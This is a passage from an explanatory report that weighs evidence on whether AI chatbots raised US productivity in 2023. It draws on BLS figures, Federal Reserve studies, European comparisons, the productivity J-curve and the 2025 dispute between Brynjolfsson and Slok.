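The big gains in TFP were in other industries. TFP rose 19.9 percent in mining, which includes oil and gas, and 6.2 percent in retail. Mining companies produced 7.9 percent more in 2023 while using 31 percent less energy and 18 percent fewer materials, and it is hard to see how chatbots could have contributed to that.

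BLS calculates how much each industry's TFP adds to the output growth of private business, which depends on the industry's weight in the economy as well as its TFP growth. The total rose by 2.3 points between 2022 and 2023, with retail's contribution rising by 1.2 points and mining's by 0.8. The part of the economy closest to AI contributed about as much as usual. Information and communication technology, which includes computer makers, data processing and computer systems design, added 0.24 points in 2023, compared with an average of 0.23 for 2007–19.

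In manufacturing, by contrast, labor productivity fell 0.4 percent in 2023, after falling 2.1 percent in 2022. The 2023 decline suggests that the year's productivity growth was not broad, though it isn't evidence against ChatGPT, since manufacturers had little use for it on the factory floor.

Regional figures also point away from AI as the cause. Private nonfarm labor productivity rose 6.5 percent in Texas in 2023, according to BLS's *Labor Productivity for Private Nonfarm in Texas* (2026). In the Northeast, with its banks, law firms and universities, it rose 0.2 percent, according to BLS's *Labor Productivity for Private Nonfarm in the Northeast Census Region* (2026). The year before, it had fallen by similar amounts in both. Texas and the Northeast differ in many ways, but a technology that mainly helps people who write, advise and analyze should not have raised productivity so much more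 in oil-producing Texas.

### An upper range for chatbots

Chatbots' contribution to productivity can be estimated by multiplying three numbers: the share of workers who used them, the share of hours each user saved, and the share of saved time that became output (pass-through). Nobody measured all three in 2023, so the late-2024 surveys are used to give upper bounds for the first two.

| | US workers, late 2024 | High case, end of 2023 | Lower case, end of 2023 |
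|---|---|---|---|
| Workers using chatbots for their job, percent | 23 | 15 | 15 |
| Hours saved per user, percent | 5.4 | 5 | 3 |
| Pass-through | Unknown | 1 | 0.5 |

The 15 percent is the rough estimate for Denmark, where use seems to have been similar to that in the United States. In the high case, with all the saved time turned into output, the gain by the end of the year is:

$$0.15 \times 0.05 \times 1 = 0.0075 = 0.75 \text{ percent}$$

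However, the official 2.0 percent compares the average for 2023 with the average for 2022, and almost nobody used ChatGPT at work in January 2023. If use climbed steadily to 15 percent by December, it averaged half that over the year, and the average productivity gain was also half its December level. In the high case, the contribution to growth is therefore about 0.4 percentage points, or roughly a fifth of the 2.0 percent. In the lower case, the gain is 0.23 percent at the end of the year, and the contribution is about 0.1 points.

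The lower of the two cases is more believable. It is consistent with a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, in which executives put the gain from all types of AI at about 0.1 percent a year.

The contribution could be higher, because the 15 percent figure leaves out programmers who used only GitHub Copilot, and Americans may have taken up chatbots faster than Danes did. If 20 percent of workers used the tools at the end of the year, and each had the full late-2024 saving of 5.4 percent, the contribution would be about 0.5 points. Measuring growth from the end of 2022 to the end of 2023 would count the whole year-end gain instead of half of it, but in the high case that would still be only 0.75 points out of 2.6, a little under a third.

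Working backwards shows how much chatbots would have had to do. For them to account for all 2.0 points, with an average of 7.5 percent of workers using them over the year, each user would have had to save:

$$\frac{0.020}{0.075} \approx 27 \text{ percent of hours}$$

That is almost 11 hours in a 40-hour week, all turned into extra output. American users in late 2024 reported saving 2.2 hours.

Productivity usually grows, so it may be fairer to ask how much chatbots contributed to the half point by which 2023's 2.0 percent growth exceeded the 2007–19 average. By that measure they look more important, and could account for most of the half point in the high case and about a fifth in the lower case. But this depends heavily on what counts as normal growth. Growth in 2023 was not unusual compared with the average since 1947, and productivity was well below where growth of 1.5 percent a year since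 2021 would have put it.

Nobody could detect such an effect in the official series either, because revisions have moved the 2023 figure by 0.8 points, twice the chatbots' contribution in the high case.

### Did industries that used more AI grow faster?

Two regional Federal Reserve banks have looked for AI's effect on productivity by comparing industries. The Kansas City Fed combined quarterly productivity data for each industry with the share of firms reporting AI use in the Census Bureau's survey. It found that labor productivity grew about 2.5 percent a year from the third quarter of 2022 to the second quarter of 2025, compared with 1.2 percent in the 2010s.

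This growth was less widely shared across industries than before. Nida Çakır Melek and Sydney Miller ranked industries from the smallest contribution to the largest and added up the contributions. Gains and losses canceled out across the lower-ranked industries, which produce about 64 percent of the economy's value added, so the net growth came from the rest. The four largest contributors were retail, information, professional and technical services, and real estate. These four had also led in the 2010s, but their contributions had nearly doubled on average.

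Industries that used more AI did grow faster. The line that best fits the data is:

$$\text{productivity growth} = 0.80 + 0.20 \times \text{percent of firms using AI}$$

An industry where 5 percent of firms used AI would be expected to grow 1.8 percent a year, compared with 4.8 percent for one where 20 percent did. The fitted line accounts for 19 percent of the variation in growth between industries (an R-squared of 0.19).

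AI use explained almost none of the variation in how much industries contributed to the speedup. Çakır Melek and Miller compared each industry's AI use with the change in its contribution to national growth since the 2010s and found an R-squared of 0.03. Manufacturing's contribution had increased more than the information sector's, although fewer manufacturers used AI.

The slope of the first line is too steep to be the effect of AI alone. It implies that an industry with 10 percentage points more firms using AI grows 2 points a year faster. If all the extra growth came from those firms, and they were of average size, their productivity would have to grow 20 points a year faster than their competitors'. No survey of companies has found anything close to this. More likely, industries that were already growing quickly, such as software, were the first to try AI. Çakır Melek and Miller acknowledge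 that causation can run both ways.

The study's comparison between AI use and growth also starts only in the last quarter of 2023, because the Census Bureau had no earlier data. The 2.5 percent growth figure is for a longer period that includes all of 2023, but that period begins in 2022, when productivity was falling, so some of the growth may be recovery.

### The United States and Europe

*International comparisons show AI effect on productivity*, by Davis at the Dallas Fed, uses exposure to AI instead of actual use of it. The three most exposed US sectors on his index are information, finance and insurance, and professional and technical services. From the start of 2024, their productivity grew 3.7 percent a year, compared with 1.7 percent in the rest of the economy. They account for 16 percent of hours worked but 40 percent of the productivity gains.

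A gap like this could also appear if software and finance had good years for reasons unrelated to AI. Davis therefore looked at the European Union, where the same sectors are just as exposed but people use AI less. He measured use with an Anthropic index of how much each country uses the company's chatbot, Claude, relative to its working-age population. At the end of 2025, the United States scored 3.69 and the EU scored 1.85, where 1 is the world average.

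In the EU as a whole, Davis found no correlation between a sector's exposure and its recent growth. Among the larger member countries, this correlation tended to be stronger where people used Claude more. Exposed sectors did poorly in Germany and Spain, which rank low in Claude use. The United States fell almost exactly on the trend line for the European countries.

This is better evidence than a comparison within one country, because it could have shown no link with AI. It is still a correlation among a few countries, as Davis says, and his title is stronger than his conclusion. The index covers one company's product, and countries that adopt Claude quickly may differ in other ways that help their software and finance firms, such as easier access to investment.

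Davis's most useful finding for 2023 is that growth in the industries AI could help least peaked that year and has declined since. The less exposed part of the economy was therefore doing unusually well in the year chatbots became popular, and the pattern that Davis links to AI comes from the years after 2023. Even if AI explains some of the growth since 2024, that isn't evidence that it raised growth in 2023.

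National figures for 2023 do not support a large AI effect either. Europeans had access to the same chatbots as Americans, except during four weeks in Italy, but GDP per hour worked fell 0.9 percent in the euro area, the largest drop since 2009, according to the OECD's *Productivity in a shifting geopolitical and economic landscape*. This measure, which covers the whole economy and not only businesses, rose 1.6 percent in the United States and an average of 0.6 percent across all OECD countries.

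Productivity in the euro area was already falling before ChatGPT was released. *Q4 2023 labour productivity in the euro area declines* (de Vries, March 2024) puts the fall for 2023 at 0.7 percent, the third in a row, and most of it came in the first half of the year. British output per hour also fell, by 0.7 percent a year in the two years to mid-2024, according to an estimate by the Resolution Foundation, a think tank, cited in Hargreaves Lansdown's *UK productivity showing sustained improvement, economists say*. The British figures are not settled, because the ONS (2026), the national statistics office, has adopted a new method that revises them back to 1997.

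Europe's 0.9 percent fall in productivity doesn't show that chatbots lowered it, because other causes could have outweighed a gain of 0.1 or even 0.4 percent. But even if no Europeans had used chatbots, the 2.5-point gap between the United States and the euro area would be several times larger than any gain chatbots could have produced. The OECD concluded that AI's effect "is not yet evident in the productivity statistics."

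### What else could have raised productivity

The most important rival explanation is that productivity was rebounding from a fall in 2022. That year, US businesses increased hours worked by 4.1 percent, but their output grew only 2.5 percent. In 2023 output grew 3.1 percent, while growth in hours dropped to about 1 percent. The slowdown in hours accounted for about five-sixths of the turnaround in productivity, and faster output growth accounted for the rest.

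Productivity may have fallen in 2022 and risen in 2023 because new employees need time to become useful. In the customer support study, new agents without the AI assistant needed most of a year to get up to speed. If a company hired many such agents in 2022, its output per hour would have fallen that year and risen the next, even without AI.

AI could have caused only a small part of the slowdown in hours by letting companies do without new staff. Growth in hours fell by 3 percentage points, while chatbots saved only 0.75 percent of hours by the end of the year under the high estimate. Nine out of ten American executives later said that AI had not affected their company's employment over three years.

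Historical data suggest that productivity growth of 2 percent, as in 2023, is not unusual after a year of decline. In the annual figures that BLS published in 2024, productivity fell in five earlier years: 1956, 1974, 1979, 1982 and 2011. Growth in the year after each decline ranged from 0 to 4.1 percent and averaged 2.0 percent, though five cases are too few to predict much.

Recovery from the 2022 fall cannot fully explain the growth in 2023, because productivity had not sunk to an unusually low level. In the Kansas City Fed's data, it stayed above its pre-pandemic trend and moved further above it from late 2022. Part of the 2022 fall may have been the end of a temporary boost from the pandemic, when many less skilled workers lost their jobs and those who remained were more productive on average. If so, less of the 2023 growth was recovery and more of it was new.

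Investment explains part of the growth, but not why it was faster than in the 2010s. BLS's *Total Factor Productivity* (2025) divides labor productivity growth in private nonfarm businesses into its sources:

| Source of growth, percentage points a year | 2007–19 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Information processing equipment | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Research and development | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Software and other intellectual property | 0.2 | 0.4 |
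| Other capital | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| Skills and experience of the workforce | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| TFP | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Labor productivity | 1.5 | 2.0 |

The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding, and BLS has since raised the TFP figure for 2023 to 1.6 percent. Capital of all kinds added 0.7 points in both periods, but research and software contributed more of that than in the 2010s, and other capital contributed less.

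Later BLS data make it doubtful that the software figure reflects AI. Packaged software added 0.5 points to the growth of capital in 2023, the same as in each of the three previous years. A rush to buy AI programs should have raised this number, although some subscriptions may count as purchased services instead of investment. Computers and similar equipment contributed slightly less in 2023 than in 2022, and the very large spending on AI data centers came later.

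Shifts toward older, more educated or better-paid workers normally add about 0.3 percentage points to annual labor productivity growth, but they added nothing in 2023.

The remaining component, TFP, accounted for all of the improvement on the 2010s. TFP is what remains after BLS subtracts everything it can measure, so a high figure shows that businesses got more out of their workers and equipment, but not how they did it. AI is one possible explanation among many. Americans had been starting businesses at an unusually high rate since 2020, and many workers changed jobs in 2021 and 2022. If the new firms were more efficient than the ones they displaced, or if people moved to jobs that suited them better, TFP would have risen a year or two later. BLS counts such movements of labor and capital as part of TFP but publishes no estimate of how much they contributed in 2023.

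## Could official statistics have missed the value?

Official statistics probably missed some of the value of AI tools in 2023, but the main arguments for this suggest the amount was modest. Under generous assumptions, unrecorded investment in new ways of working was about 0.4 percent of business output, and the benefit to people who used chatbots for free was about 0.1 percent of GDP. Falling prices may have hidden part of the gain at work, but they can't have increased it.

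### Investment that nobody records

The best-developed argument for mismeasurement is in *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021). A general-purpose technology needs a lot of further investment before it pays off, and much of that is intangible, such as training and new procedures. National accounts count software and research as investment but mostly leave out these other assets, even though they count the hours staff spend creating them. Measured productivity growth is therefore too low while firms build the assets and too high once they pay off.

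Suppose a company has 100 employees who each produce $100,000 of output a year. In year 1, four of them stop their usual work to redesign how the company uses a chatbot. In year 2, they return to their old jobs, and the new methods make everyone 5 percent more productive.

| | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded output, $ million | 10.0 | 9.6 | 10.5 |
| New methods, valued at cost, $ million | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
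| Recorded productivity growth, percent | | −4.0 | +9.4 |
| Growth if the new methods count as output, percent | | 0.0 | +5.0 |

The company produced as much in year 1 as before, but part of that output was an asset that doesn't appear in its accounts. The accounts therefore show a bad year followed by a very good one. TFP is even more misleading in year 2, because the new methods are a form of capital whose contribution statisticians don't subtract.

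The missing amounts can be large over a long period. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that counting the intangible assets related to computer hardware and software would make US TFP 15.9 percent higher than the official level at the end of 2017. If that gap took 40 years to build up, official statistics understated annual TFP growth by an average of a little under 0.4 percentage points.

Nobody measured how many hours went into such work in 2023, but the Census Bureau's survey gives some idea of the limits. On its broadest question, firms using AI that winter employed about 20 percent of workers, and half of these firms had changed nothing to use it. Suppose the other half employed 10 percent of all workers, and every one of those workers spent a full week of the year (2 percent of their hours) on training and new procedures. Suppose also that the people who used chatbots at work, an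 average of about 7.5 percent of workers over the year, each spent an hour a week learning how:

$$0.10 \times 0.02 + 0.075 \times 0.025 \approx 0.004 = 0.4 \text{ percent of hours}$$

If none of this had happened in 2022, and the results were worth what they cost, official statistics understated 2023 growth by about 0.4 percentage points. Both assumptions about hours are generous, since much of the AI in the survey was older than ChatGPT and many employees of these firms would never have used it. For the statistics to have missed a full percentage point of growth, all staff at the companies that made changes would have had to spend about 8 percent of their time on them, or more than three hours a week.

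The new methods could have been worth more than they cost, but they could also have been worthless, especially at firms that were only trying AI out. If a company trained its staff on a tool and then dropped the tool, the training was a cost, and the official figures correctly showed no extra output.

### What people would accept to give up a chatbot

GDP values a product at its price, so a free chatbot adds almost nothing to GDP, however useful people find it. Economists can estimate the missing benefit, the consumer surplus, by asking people how much money they would accept to go without the product. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools for one month, starting the next morning, for a sum picked at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. Each person saw one offer.

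More people accept as the offer rises. The researchers fitted a curve to the share who refused at each amount, and the area under that curve up to $500 gives the average value per user. In July 2025 it was $98 a month. Multiplying by 98.8 million users and 12 months gives the total:

$$98 \times 98.8 \text{ million} \times 12 \approx \$116 \text{ billion a year}$$

By March 2026 the average had risen to $124.50 and the total to $172 billion. Nguyen reports in *What is generative AI worth?* that the total reached $183 billion in July 2026 because growth in the number of users outweighed a slight fall in the value per user.

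The median value was far lower than the average. Half of users would have given up the tools for $3.39 in July 2025 and for about $11 in March 2026. In the March survey, 12 percent of people refused even $500. Counted at $500 each, they account for $60 of the $124.50 average. The total is much too high if some of them refused because they disliked the question or didn't believe the offer, but too low if they meant it, because the researchers counted none of the value above $500.

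No survey measured how much users valued AI tools in 2023. The closest is a small one from December 2024, in which Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a median value of 52 cents a month and concluded that earlier valuations were minimal. Yet in a newspaper article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), Collis and Brynjolfsson estimated the consumer surplus for 2024 at $97 billion. The two figures are consistent only if a minority of users valued the tools at hundreds of dollars a month.

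A high estimate for 2023 can use the $98 average from July 2025, even though the tools were worse in 2023. By February 2024, 23 percent of US adults, or about 60 million people, had ever used ChatGPT. If the number grew steadily from almost zero, it averaged 30 million over 2023:

$$98 \times 30 \text{ million} \times 12 \approx \$35 \text{ billion}$$

That is a little over 0.1 percent of US GDP. It would be a real benefit, and for some people a large one, but not an economic boom that official statistics missed. Adding the surplus to the value of working time saved would also count some of the benefit twice, because almost half of the users in the 2026 survey used AI for their jobs, and they asked for more money to give it up than other users did.

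### Time saved at home

GDP also excludes work that people do for themselves, such as comparing insurance policies or helping a child with homework. In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) looked for gains in this kind of work, using browsing records from the home computers of more than 200,000 US households between 2021 and 2024. They concluded that ChatGPT made people 76 to 176 percent more efficient at productive online tasks, such as studying, looking for a job and researching a question.

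Blank and his coauthors used the websites households had visited in 2021 to predict which would adopt ChatGPT, then compared households by that prediction. Simply comparing users with nonusers would not work, because starting a college course, for example, could lead someone both to sign up for ChatGPT and to change their browsing. They found that adopting ChatGPT raised leisure browsing by about 150 log points, to roughly four and a half times its earlier level, while time on productive tasks stayed the same.

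The efficiency gain is an inference from these two results, because browsing records don't show how much anyone got done. Normally, people who spend more time online also spend more time on productive tasks there. In these households, time on productive tasks didn't rise, and the researchers explain this in their model by assuming the tasks took less time than before.

There are good reasons to doubt the size of the effect. Time on productive sites did not fall, so the extra hours of leisure browsing must have come from something the data leave out, such as phone use or time away from screens. Past browsing is also a weak predictor of ChatGPT use. Households whose 2021 browsing overlapped one standard deviation more with what ChatGPT can do were only 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used it by the end of 2024. The method attributes the whole difference in browsing to that small difference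 in use, which in effect multiplies the browsing difference, and any error in it, by about 40. Finally, 2021 was a pandemic year, and households that were studying and job hunting online then may have returned to entertainment by 2024 even without ChatGPT, although Blank and colleagues adjust for each household's broad mix of browsing.

ChatGPT may well have saved people time at home, as it did at work. But the study doesn't give a separate figure for 2023, and the consumer surplus already includes any saving that year, because people would consider it when deciding how much money to ask for. Productivity figures are not designed to record the benefit of extra leisure at home, or of the rest that some Korean workers took during the working day.

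### When output gets cheaper

Serdar Ozkan, then an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, has suggested that gains could also disappear because the things AI makes easy to produce become more abundant and therefore less valuable. Anyone can now make marketing materials or an animation, for example, so both sell for less than they used to. Ozkan made this argument in an interview about research on company earnings calls (Lichtenberg 2026, *Fed study*), not in the research itself.

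Whether official statistics capture the gain depends on how statisticians account for price changes. Suppose a design studio sells 100 brochures a year at $1,000 each. With AI, the same staff make 200 a year, but competition cuts the price to $500, so annual revenue stays at $100,000. Statisticians calculate real output by dividing revenue by a price index. If the index shows that brochures now cost half as much, measured real output doubles, but if it misses the price cut, measured real output stays the same.

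The price index could easily miss the value because no two design or legal jobs are quite the same, which makes it hard to find the price of the same job a year later. But when these services are sold to other businesses, as many are, the error largely cancels out in the national total. If a bakery chain buys brochures from a design studio, statisticians underestimate both what the studio produced and what the bakery used up, so the bakery looks more productive than it is. Only errors in measuring sales to final buyers, such as households, distort the total.

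Ozkan also points out a problem that better price data would not fix. The second hundred brochures are probably less useful than the first, so doubling their number doesn't double the benefit.

The interview gives no estimate of how much value official statistics may have missed. In 2023 that amount can't have been larger than the productivity gain, which was about 0.4 percentage points of growth in the high case and 0.1 in the lower one. Those figures are based on hours saved, not official output, so they already include anything the price indexes missed.

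Executives would have had good reason to tell investors about any gains that official statistics missed. For the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026), Ozkan, Kalyani and Sullivan used a language model to sort sentences about productivity from 490,000 earnings calls by 5,198 US companies. The share that mentioned AI was close to zero before ChatGPT and rose quickly in 2023. But in both 2023 and 2025, about 95 percent of the sentences that mentioned AI were about future gains, compared with about three-quarters of other sentences about productivity. Companies were evidently not aware of large gains from 2023 that the statistics had missed.

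### Electricity, computers and the missing failures

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, applies the line to AI in *Waiting for the AI J-Curve*. Optimists like the comparison too, because computers did eventually raise productivity.

Electricity took longer to raise productivity. Daly (2026), in *The AI Moment?*, dates the basic discoveries to the 1820s to 1840s, commercial electric lighting to 1879 and the strong growth in US productivity to 1920–40. Replacing a factory's steam engine with an electric motor did not achieve much by itself. In the 1900s, more manufacturers began giving each machine its own motor, and the large gains came after they redesigned their factories around this change. Daly, who heads the San Francisco Fed, sees a parallel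 in banks that use AI to check documents in a loan application but leave the rest of the process unchanged.

Part of the delay in seeing productivity gains from computers came from the data. Figures published in 1995 and 1996 showed no acceleration in productivity, but later revisions showed that the acceleration had started before 1995. Alan Greenspan, who chaired the Federal Reserve, had distrusted the early figures because they didn't fit with the surge in spending on information technology. Revisions have already raised productivity growth for 2023 from 1.2 to 2.0 percent, and could still raise it further.

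These precedents can't show how long AI will take, because the duration depends on the starting point. Electricity took almost a century from the first discoveries, but about 40 years from commercial lighting. Daly traces AI back to the 1940s and 1950s, which would make it about 70 years old when ChatGPT appeared. Kalyani told Lichtenberg that technologies typically take 20 to 30 years to spread.

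A more basic problem is that electricity and computers are famous because they succeeded. Technologies that never succeeded also had slow starts. Suppose someone in 2022 gave AI an even chance of transforming the economy. Productivity would show little effect in 2023 whether AI was going to succeed slowly or fail, so the year's figures should have left those odds roughly unchanged.

Later evidence can separate the two possibilities:

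- If the J-curve is right, companies that reorganized early should pull ahead of similar ones that only bought subscriptions.
- Gains should continue, or grow, when companies spend less time on training and redesign. If that work winds down and productivity stays flat, the assets were worth little.
- TFP should rise as well as labor productivity, which spending on data centers can raise by itself.

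If companies keep investing heavily, however, someone who accepts the J-curve can use it to dismiss weak productivity figures in any year. The only way to check that explanation is to estimate, at least roughly, how much companies are investing.

Nor would later success prove that the gains existed in 2023. The factories of the 1920s didn't make those of the 1880s more productive.

### The dispute over 2025

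In February 2026, Erik Brynjolfsson said in the *Financial Times* that the productivity take-off had become visible. He estimated that US productivity had grown about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly twice the previous decade's average of 1.4 percent (Ma 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). The government had just cut its count of jobs added that year from 584,000 to 181,000, while forecasters expected GDP to grow at an annual rate of 3.7 percent in the final quarter. Productivity was rising because output was growing with hardly any more workers. Brynjolfsson believed that the economy was moving from the investment phase of the J-curve to a "harvest phase," but cautioned that confirming a trend would take several more periods of growth.

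That week, Slok saw no sign of AI in employment, productivity or inflation, or in the profit margins of large companies outside the seven biggest technology firms. He wrote in the Apollo note that there might be a J-curve, with the effect coming later, but added, "Maybe not." His doubts were partly about who would profit. Computer makers in the 1980s could charge high prices for a new product, but competition was already pushing the price of language models toward zero, so any large gain would have to come from the companies that used them.

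The Decoder raised objections to Brynjolfsson's reading that don't depend on Slok's. The data are noisy, it is hard to prove what caused the growth, and some of it may have come from building AI infrastructure rather than from using AI.

Official data soon lowered the 2.7 percent figure. The first annual figure for 2025, published in March, was 2.2 percent, according to CME Group. A revision then cut it to 2.1 percent and also lowered fourth-quarter output growth, which had looked strong. Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4* gives business output growth for that quarter as 1.5 percent at an annual rate, down from the 2.6 percent that the Bureau of Labor Statistics first reported. By November 2026 the estimate of productivity growth for 2025 was 2.3 percent, well above the average Brynjolfsson used. But growth was 3.2 percent in 2024, so it slowed in the year of the supposed take-off.

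Productivity growth has stayed fairly good since. Productivity rose 2.1 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. In the third quarter alone, it grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, with only 0.3 percent in manufacturing, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). In *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, Li (2026) attributes the US expansion to a pickup in labor productivity.

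TFP growth looks much weaker. The St. Louis Fed economists cite 0.07 percent over the four quarters to early 2026, using a version of TFP that also adjusts for how intensively companies use their workers and equipment. That fits the objection about infrastructure better than a harvest of productivity gains. By June, Slok himself had come to see AI as the main reason the United States was growing faster than other economies, but he attributed this to investment in *AI and Financial Stability* (Slok, 2026).

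Brynjolfsson has the stronger argument about labor productivity, which has grown faster than its old average for three years, but Slok has the stronger argument about whether anyone can yet trace that growth to AI use. They disagree much less about 2023. Brynjolfsson places that year in the investment phase, when companies were still paying for gains they hoped to get later.
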